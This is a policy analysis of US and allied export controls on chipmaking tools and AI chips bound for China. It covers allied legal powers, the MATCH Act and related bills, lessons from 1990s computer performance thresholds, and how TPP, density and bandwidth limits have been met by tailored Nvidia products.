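If an American firm stops selling China a tool and a Japanese firm sells an equivalent, China loses little and the American firm loses a customer. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines whether allied governments have the legal powers to prevent this.

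Most allies can put advanced chips and tools on a national control list, but few can do much more. The European Union and its members have no equivalent of the Entity List and must use sanctions law to restrict a specific firm. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but on narrower grounds than the United States. No ally has a real counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. Allied limits on services, such as repairing machines, apply only to work connected with weapons of mass destruction. The United States faced a similar constraint until October 2022, when BIS decided that helping China to make advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons.

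The Wassenaar Arrangement offers little help. Adding an item to its list requires the consent of every participant, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Its founding document also forbids measures aimed at any one state.

The Netherlands and Japan therefore acted under their own laws. According to Allen and Goldston, the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch to restrict exports of EUV machines in 2019 by showing them classified intelligence. In an internal 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. In March 2023 both governments announced wider controls, and Japan's covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch extended theirs to more DUV machines in September 2024 and to measuring and testing equipment in 2025. Neither government named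 China as the target.

The delay before enforcement let China buy more chipmaking equipment. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan. Because both governments eventually acted under laws they already had, Allen and Goldston conclude that missing legal powers cannot fully explain the delay. They leave open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance was more to blame.

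Gaps remained after the new rules took effect. The table gives McGuire's account of them in November 2025.

| What China wants to buy | American firms | Dutch and Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools, for any buyer | Barred | Mostly barred, but some DUV machines allowed |
| Less advanced tools, for an advanced fab | Barred | Largely allowed |
| Repairs and maintenance at an advanced fab | Barred | Largely allowed |
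| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Barred for most toolmakers | Allowed, unless specially designed for a controlled tool |

Maintenance may be the most important gap in the controls. The Dutch government reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines already in China, but McGuire testified that allied firms still had staff at SMIC and Huawei sites. He thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. If he is right, a ban on servicing would reduce output at fabs China has already equipped, which a ban on new sales cannot do.

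American firms have found gaps in the controls too. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that they still sell tools to China by exporting them from other countries. Similarly, when Japan began to require licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no rule covering its technology abroad.

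### How far Chinese toolmaking has come

The narrow argument holds only while China cannot make the tools itself. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market and 14 percent of the Chinese market. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips, which were first sold in 2004 and are nine generations behind the best. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines.

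These figures mostly predate the heaviest Chinese investment, and Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. In 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was racing to build up the whole supply chain, including etching and deposition tools and "even advanced lithography machines", according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In hearing, Congress says China stealing American AI models*. Chan judged that export controls had "bought us some time".

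By late 2026 China still depended heavily on foreign machines. In January Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at Tencent, told a conference at Tsinghua University that "the main bottleneck is production capacity", according to congressional testimony from FDD (2026). In November 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report, put China's share of ASML's sales for the year at about 20 percent. Chinese fabs would be unlikely to spend so much on foreign machines if domestic ones could do the same work. But some of that spending may be stockpiling, and sales figures are weak evidence of how close the laboratories are to a working machine.

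ASML maintains that stricter controls would speed up Chinese toolmaking. This is plausible because a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an inferior Chinese machine, and a toolmaker without customers cannot learn from its mistakes. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it would pursue self-reliance anyway, and selling it better tools would only help. His examples show that China can start an industrial programme without an embargo, but not that an embargo would bring the programme no extra funding or customers. The strongest point in his favour is that the machines are hard to build. If the work takes a decade even with full state backing, the controls can do a great deal before China catches up.

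### The argument for covering the whole country

Before October 2022, the United States barred sales of advanced chips to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but let commercial firms buy the same chips. Shell companies bought them for the military, and Allen and Goldston judge that the policy mostly failed to stop these indirect sales. Supporters of the broad argument conclude that no rule based on the buyer's identity will work under military-civil fusion.

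Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the aim as getting to "the point of no Chinese military end-users". He also wants to keep American AI from strengthening China's economy, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). A few days later, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce. *Building Our Enemy*, an article in the partisan magazine The New American, quotes their complaint that some equipment controls applied only to "certain specified entities in China, rather than on a countrywide basis".

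Tools can change hands after delivery. IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026), a summary by a components distributor, reports the lawmakers' argument that once a machine is inside China, American officials have little means to check which fab uses it. McGuire adds that China builds fabs and reorganises companies faster than BIS can list them. He wants a country-wide ban on all equipment capable of advanced production. He would also bar every advanced Chinese fab and toolmaker from American and allied technology, and suspend allies' exemptions from American rules until their own rules match.

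Others apply the same reasoning to finished chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the House China committee that there should be "no licenses granted for advanced AI chips to China, period". Like Feith, he compares such sales to arming the Soviet Union. The comparison assumes that an AI chip is closer to a rocket than to a machine tool, although most buyers are businesses.

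### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills along these lines. The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026) reported that in December 2025 a group of senators proposed that the Commerce Department refuse all licences for advanced chips to China for 30 months. The same month, Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to leave another chip proposal out of the annual defence bill. A year later three measures had a much better chance. The votes in the table come from Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, and from a letter of support that the think tank American Compass published.

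| Bill | What it would do | House Foreign Affairs Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other adversaries for at least 18 months, and let Congress review other sensitive chip exports | 42–2, January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Require technology that verifies the location of advanced chips | 42–0, March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment, or apply American rules to their firms | 36–8, April 2026 |

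The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), goes furthest. The version introduced in April gives American agencies 60 days to list the machines and Chinese fabs it covers. They must then ask allies for country-wide controls on those machines and a policy of refusing licences to supply or service the listed fabs. If an ally has not complied after 150 days, the agencies must extend American jurisdiction to its exports. They can claim jurisdiction over a machine if it has any American content or contains chips made with American technology, as nearly every machine does. They can postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days. The law would expire after five years.

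The text names fifteen Chinese firms, including Huawei, SMIC, the memory maker ChangXin and the toolmaker NAURA, as "especially crucial" to military-civil fusion. It combines the two arguments by pairing country-wide controls on a limited set of machines with a ban on nearly all technology for certain firms.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, said that the bill contains all three measures and that both chambers still had to vote on it. Even if the bill passes, it will stop short of what Alperovitch asked for. The chip ban is temporary, and negotiators cut it from two years to 18 months, according to an article republished by Senator Banks's office (2026). The ban also targets chips a generation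 newer than the H200, and American rules still allow H200 exports case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The narrow argument requires the cooperation of governments that have objected strongly. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", and his parliament sent Congress a warning, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not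 imposed".

Supporters can answer that Washington has had years to win its allies' agreement. Feith testified in June 2026 that the administration's talks with allies had "not yet yielded results", and the MATCH Act provides for diplomacy first. ASML cannot build its machines without American parts, so coercion is also more likely to succeed than it was in 1982, when European firms kept supplying the Soviet pipeline. But each time Washington uses that dependence, it gives European firms a reason to find other suppliers, and Washington would lose its leverage over ASML if they succeeded.

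### Does the short list stay short?

The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. In September 2022, however, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, officials could stop adding controls once they had secured that lead. The new goal sets no such limit, since almost anything a fab uses contributes something to China's progress.

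The controls then spread beyond advanced machines. The October 2022 rules already covered specially designed parts and the work of American engineers at advanced fabs. Over the next two years, BIS added more machines and high-bandwidth memory, and put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. The December 2024 rule extended to foreign tools containing any American-origin chip, a category that includes chips made anywhere with American machines. Allen and Goldston observe that this category covers "effectively all chips on earth". The short-lived diffusion rule also covered AI model weights, which are unrelated to scarce machinery.

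Most of these steps have a good defence. A ban on machines achieves little if China can buy the parts and assemble them. The parts come from the same few countries as the machines, and a longer control list can still be limited to scarce items. The defence is weaker for McGuire's hope of stopping China from "dominating mature-node manufacturing", meaning the older chips that go into cars and household appliances. Those chips are common, and the reason to control the tools that make them is fear that other countries will come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

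The controls have also loosened in places, as with the H200 decision and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Feith noted that new Entity List additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. But he attributes the rule's suspension to Chinese threats of retaliation, whereas officials following Flynn's reasoning would drop an item when China could make it or buy it elsewhere. The MATCH Act's annual reviews would give them a regular chance to do so.

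### Mostly civilian buyers

China imported $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than it spent on oil. In 2022, about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, including companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. Nobody in Congress proposes to stop this trade. Even people who want controls on the whole country need a list of goods to restrict, and in practice their controls would apply to every Chinese buyer of the most advanced chips and tools.

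Most of those buyers are also civilian. This raises doubts about whether a country-wide ban would work, as well as whether it is fair, because a government short of chips can decide who goes without. If China lost half of its advanced chips, the army could take what it needed from the rest, as the Soviet armed forces probably did. The shortage would then fall on the users who matter least to American security, such as online retailers and universities.

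Supporters have two replies. One is that the army depends on civilian companies for its AI. It may need few chips of its own, but it adapts models from laboratories that need tens of thousands, and Beijing cannot protect the army from a shortage that sets those laboratories back. This is a serious argument if the military uses the newest models, but a weaker one for simpler tasks, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage.

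The other reply is that slowing China's civilian AI is worth doing for its own sake. McGuire describes a technological competition that includes quantum computing, robotics and biotechnology, and Feith warns that Chinese firms with American chips would build better models and cloud services and sell them around the world. On this view, losses to Chinese civilian firms are part of the benefit. But treating these losses as a benefit makes it harder to tell allies that the controls concern weapons, and it supports China's claim at the WTO that the security argument is a pretext.

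## Can a performance threshold separate common chips from strategic ones?

Even a ban that covers every buyer in China needs a list of goods, and for chips that list consists mostly of numerical thresholds. Officials can apply a performance threshold without knowing anything about the buyer. But the threshold works only if a rival's military needs the products above it and everyone else buys the products below it. American officials tried to set such a threshold for computers in the 1990s, and the researchers who advised them provided a method for testing whether a threshold is worth setting.

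### Two limits

The method comes from a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Three years later Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) extended it in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. In their account, controls on computers can be effective only if three premises hold:

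- some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved, or can be solved only badly, without high-performance computers;
- some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems;
- high-performance computers have features that let a government control them.

A performance threshold works only if it falls between two limits. The lower limit is the performance of the best machines that are already too common to control, and the upper limit is the minimum performance that important military work needs. If officials set the threshold below the lower limit, they are trying to control machines that anyone can buy. If they set it above the upper limit, a rival can lawfully buy machines fast enough for that work. Once common machines are fast enough for the military work, no threshold can work.

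The lower limit depends on what counts as too common to control. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that the 1995 study considered a computer's power, how easily its owner can upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether resellers handle it, and the price of the cheapest version. The study treated a machine as uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. It put that point at about two years after a model went on open sale, when the first owners start replacing their machines and the maker loses track of the old ones.

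The study measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others at 10,000 or more. In 1995, a threshold could therefore protect both groups of applications only if it was set in a narrow range just below 7,000. By 1997, a threshold would be able to protect only the applications that ran at 10,000 or more.

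The Clinton administration used these figures in January 1996, when it sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, and countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. For China, Russia and others in the third tier, civilian buyers needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one starting at 2,000. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

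### What the auditors found

GAO objected that the 1995 study gave no evidence for its central claim. The study had not calculated what tracking would cost, and its estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own enquiries found evidence against the claim. American companies dominated the market abroad, two of their three Japanese competitors reported no sales to third-tier countries, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study called machines of twice that speed uncontrollable.

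The upper limit was no firmer, because the study listed what American programmes used; the government did not systematically collect data on other countries' programmes. A later Energy Department study suggested that how much fast computers help a nuclear weapons programme varies by country. They would help China most, particularly if a treaty banned testing, and Russia less, because it had already tested so much. A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers.

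The computing power American engineers use for a task is also a poor guide to what the task requires, because they use the machines they have. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service study, repeats an account that the F-22 fighter was designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. The Stanford figures put advanced aircraft design at 20,000 MTOPS or more. If both are right, a rival willing to wait longer for results could do the work with about a twentieth of the computing power.

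Separating civilian from military buyers also worked poorly. Sixteen or seventeen IBM computers reached Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. The laboratory's head of computational mathematics co-wrote *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint American and Russian paper on whether such machines could be controlled.

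### The threshold passes the military uses

In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The threshold rose to 1,500 in 1994 and kept rising with the market. The table lists some of the military uses that McLoughlin and Fergusson compiled from the Stanford studies, each with the first threshold for China and Russia that exceeded its MTOPS figure.

| Military work | MTOPS it used | First threshold above that level |
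|---|---|---|
| Designing strike aircraft; sensors for finding submarines | 4,000–6,000 | 7,000, January 1996, civilian buyers only |
| Modelling shallow seabeds for submarine design | 8,000–9,000 | 12,300, July 1999, civilian buyers only |
| Simulating nuclear blasts | about 10,500–21,000 | 28,000, August 2000 |
| Preparing templates for automatic target recognition | 24,000 or more | 28,000, August 2000 |
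| Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | 85,000, January 2001 |
| Processing signals from towed sonar arrays | over 120,000 | 190,000, January 2002 |

Within six years the threshold had passed every entry. The administration had kept raising it to match the lower limit and had given up on keeping it below the upper one. It had little choice if it wanted American firms to export ordinary equipment. A single Intel Itanium processor rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them rated 190,000, which is reportedly why the administration chose that figure as the threshold in 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

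Clusters undermined the threshold more than faster processors did. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers linked so that each works on part of a problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, when the licence threshold was 28,000. None of the individual computers in these clusters was subject to controls. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security", and GAO called the whole control system ineffective.

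Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But Los Alamos staff also said that China and India had the necessary expertise, and in 1999 a House committee found that Chinese users were already linking weaker machines.

Critics looked for a better measure than MTOPS and did not find one. Officials could count processors, but nobody agreed on what one processor was. They could restrict the switches and cables that join computers, but other countries sold those cheaply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter" measured a system adequately, and wanted to abolish the controls. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending them, but a 1998 law prevented it. Others thought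 an imperfect benchmark was better than none. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed.

By 1998 the Stanford researchers Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had themselves become more doubtful, judging that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many important applications, but hardly any that were vital, within a rival's reach and impossible without a computer whose export could still be controlled.

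### Measuring an AI chip

American chip rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step that counts as two operations. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

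The score includes bit length because a chip can trade precision for speed. Most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without bit length, a chip's score would depend on which speed its maker advertised. If the scores at different bit lengths still differ, the highest one counts. The speeds must also be for ordinary "dense" data, since chips can skip zeros in some data, which lets makers advertise double the speed.

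Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The H100, its successor, performs about 989 trillion of these operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The next table shows the same calculation for five products, based on Nvidia's published specifications. The H20 is the weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card.

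| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 609 | 8.7 | no fast link | about 1,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H100, H20 and H200 have the same area because they use the same piece of silicon. Nvidia disables most of the computing units to make an H20, and attaches larger and faster memory to make an H200.

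A chip's total processing performance is calculated from the maker's own specifications, so someone has to check it. The January 2026 rule requires an American laboratory to test chips bound for China, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets it test a sample from each batch. Factories that make chips to other firms' designs have a harder task, since they see a chip's layout but not its marketing material. BIS therefore presumes that advanced processors from designers it has not approved are data-centre chips above the threshold. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways a factory can rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

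### Chips built to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and chip-to-chip bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth condition was a sensible response to the clusters of the 1990s. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, and slow links delay the work.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so it set no limit on the processing power of a chip that exchanged data slowly enough. Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power for AI as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the rule's threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work so that the chips needed to communicate less.

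The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in its 2022 rule a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS had defended the 2022 rule's sudden start by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up. They could still stock up on Nvidia's redesigned chips, buying A800s for about a year and H800s for about seven months. Some companies complained that only a handful of specialists could follow the rules. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation for chips.

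The new test dropped chip-to-chip bandwidth. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence, and so did weaker chips of high density. Without density, a maker could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sold them as a set. The strictest category included chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covered two kinds of chips:

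- those with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6;
- those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed three chips to fall outside the limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, and a density of 2.9, under the 3.2 limit. The L20 is under the same two limits, with a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.1. The L2 is denser than either, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the 1,600 threshold.

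None of these chips broke the rule. BIS publishes exact limits, so Nvidia could design chips for its Chinese customers that stayed within them. The density rule achieved far more than the rule on chip-to-chip bandwidth, because the H20 complied with it by having only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. But BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does.

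In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately, using another density measure, bandwidth divided by the area of the memory package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory built to the 2018-era HBM2 standard generally remains exportable, while later generations do not. But the rule did not apply to memory already joined to a processor, as in the H20. The government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 with a letter. Nvidia told investors that the letter also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth. The limit on memory bandwidth was reportedly 1,400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, reportedly reached 1,398.

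The January 2026 rule, which moved the H200 to case-by-case review, combines the two measures, covering chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. This time the limits fit an existing product, AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names beside the H200. It has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. The rule also applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. That should stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit under the 21,000 limit, and it is the best protection against such tailoring in any of these rules. But it ties the policy to ageing products, so BIS will eventually have to admit newer ones, or the arrangement will lapse as makers stop producing the H200.

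The earlier limits were also based on a product. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 against a limit of 4,800, a bandwidth of 600, exactly at the limit, and a density of 6.0 against a limit of 5.92. BIS evidently chose an existing chip to stop and set the numbers to match. Under the Stanford method, it would have started from the military work.

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards draw video game scenes by doing many simple calculations at once, which is also what AI needs. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2022 within days of the first chip rule, had a higher TPP than the A100, the chip the rule was meant to stop. The rule did not cover the RTX 4090 because gaming cards lack fast links to one another.

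When BIS dropped the link condition in 2023, it needed another way to spare ordinary gamers. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. The density test, which would otherwise have caught many mid-range cards, does not apply to these chips. For a few strong cards above 4,800, BIS created Notified Advanced Computing, a procedure that lets a seller notify the agency in advance and ship if it does not object.

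Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, exceeded the threshold. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which had a TPP of about 4,700. When the RTX 5090 followed in 2025 with a TPP of about 6,700, the Chinese version, the 5090 D, had a TPP of 4,750. A later version of the 5090 D kept the same processing power but reduced memory bandwidth from about 1,800 gigabytes per second to 1,344, just under the reported limit of 1,400.

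Gamers lose little, but officials have a problem because "designed or marketed" describes the seller's plans, and a buyer can still put the card in a data centre. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* refers to demand for the RTX Pro 5500, an export-compliant workstation card. Demand that large does not come from designers and film editors. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes compliant cards and renting abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia computing, and reports that both were running short.

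A card without fast links is poorly suited to training the largest models. It can still train small ones well enough, including those that spot vehicles in drone footage, and it can run models trained by others. BIS could lower the limit for gaming cards to prevent this, but it would then be licensing consumer goods. The Pentagon faced the same problem with personal computers in the 1980s.

### Running models instead of training them

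TPP is a better measure of a chip's usefulness for training a model than for inference, which means running a finished one. In training, a chip loads part of the model and uses it on a large batch of examples before loading the next part. It does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches, so its speed depends mostly on processing power. In inference, the model produces text one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each piece. Because it finishes the arithmetic quickly, it then has to wait for more data.

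An H20 can generate text for a single user about a fifth faster than an H100, although its total processing performance (TPP) is less than a sixth of the H100's. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them to produce each token, a short piece of text. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 57.

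The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because it can then use each weight several times before fetching the next. Long questions also favour the H100, since a chip can process the whole question at once. A company with many users would still prefer H100s for much of its work. But TPP is a poor guide to how the chips compare, and the 2,400 threshold was meant to leave China with weak chips.

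Inference also takes up a growing share of AI computing, even in training. Developers now improve models by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts, and producing those attempts is inference. Armies, too, will mostly run models rather than train them, and the low-power chips inside weapons fall below all of these limits.

Adding memory bandwidth to the rule, as BIS did in January 2026, corrects much of the error for present designs but may not suit the next ones. In August 2026 Liu, in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, reported that Nvidia planned to ship a few chips tailored for Chinese customers by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* reported the company's reply that it had no plans for such a product. Groq's processors are built for inference and keep a model's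 weights in memory on the chip. The January limit covers only the bandwidth of DRAM, a different kind of memory, so it would miss the main strength of such a design. The TPP and density limits would still apply, but a maker willing to give up some computing performance could probably meet both.

Each new measure makes the controls harder to get around, and the chips Nvidia has sold to China under successive rules have been worse than its best. But the process is slow, and BIS has acted only after a product exposed a gap in the rules.

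### Is there a workable range now?

The lower limit for a workable threshold today is roughly the TPP of the best gaming card, about 6,700. The entry threshold of 4,800 is already below this, which is why BIS needs a special exemption for consumer goods. The best data-centre chips are far above it. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of Nvidia's B300 at 23.6 times the H20's, or about 56,000, and 3.54 times the H200's. Few products with a TPP between 7,000 and 56,000 are in common use outside data centres. A customs officer can use a specification sheet to tell them from a gaming card, whereas in 2000 no one could distinguish a server from a cluster of office computers that way.

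The problem is worse by the Stanford study's own test, which put the point where tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, because Nvidia sells AI chips by the million. But one H100 has little strategic value. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in one place, with enough power to run them, and a large data centre is easier to find than a single chip.

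In November 2026 BIS began to count total computing power in its rule on remote access. The rule applies when a data centre provides companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H100s or 215 B300s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. GAO asked for a way to address clusters in 2000, and this rule provides one. But it works only where somebody can see the whole installation, and a threshold for shipments still has to apply to each chip separately.

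Another possible lower limit for the threshold is the performance of the chips China can make itself. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so a comparable chip is available from a supplier that American rules do not reach. But they put Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect it to fall to 2.2 percent in 2027, so a threshold set at the level of the 910C would still deny China a great many chips. The 1990s method was based on whether a rival could get a comparable machine. That was reasonable when a weapons laboratory needed one or two, but for AI the number of chips a rival can get matters as much.

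The main gap in the case for a threshold is the upper limit. In the introduction to its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance, but it doesn't specify the level of performance any of these needs. GAO criticized the 1996 computer rule for the same omission. The criticism is stronger for the 2023 rule, since the Stanford researchers had at least drawn up a list.

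Perhaps no single-chip performance threshold can separate common chips from strategic ones. Chinese firms that lost access to Nvidia's best chips have linked larger numbers of weaker ones, at a higher cost. In raw total processing performance (TPP), 6.7 H20s equal one H100. A threshold therefore raises the price of computing, like a tax. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s. Once China could buy the H200, the ratio fell to 2.57. These comparisons use list prices and peak speed, and leave out memory, where the H20 is strong.

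Paying five times the usual price for chips is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to train a leading model on tens of thousands of them, but a trivial expense for an army unit with a small image-recognition program. A threshold can therefore protect an American lead in the largest models, if the price is high enough, but it cannot keep the armed forces from the many uses of AI that take little computing.

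### How long a threshold lasts

The 1990s rules failed partly because ordinary computers improved quickly. Gaming cards have recently improved more slowly. Nvidia's best gaming card had a TPP of about 2,300 in 2020, 5,300 in 2022 and 6,700 in early 2025, doubling every 2.8 years. At that rate, a gaming card would match the H200 in about mid-2028 and pass the 21,000 limit in the second half of 2029. Three products are too few to establish a reliable trend, and a memory shortage or a change in what gamers want could shift those dates by years.

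Data-centre chips have advanced faster than gaming cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, although they doubt that the pace will last. If it did, the gap between the best gaming card and the best data-centre chip would keep growing, and BIS could still set a threshold between them well after 2029, though it would have to keep moving it.

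Raising a threshold and leaving it fixed both cause problems. Officials in the 1990s raised theirs repeatedly, and by 2002 it no longer protected any of the military work on the Stanford list. BIS has kept its threshold at 4,800 since 2022, so the rule has become stricter every year without any decision to tighten it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the 2025 rules held exports to a level that Nvidia's chips had passed in 2020. The H200 decision then raised the level at which China might get a licence, going from 2,368 to about 15,800 in a single step.

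A schedule fixed in advance would be better than either. BIS could tie the threshold to the best consumer card on general sale and review it every year, so that companies knew what to expect and gaming cards needed no exemption. But Nvidia would then have a reason to make its gaming cards faster, and BIS would still have no military requirement to compare the rising threshold with. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that a technological lead protected by export controls can last, and note that Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery failed to stop rival industries from developing in America and Europe. The ban stayed in force until the middle of the nineteenth century, long after those rivals had their own machines.

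## Can military buyers be told from civilian ones?

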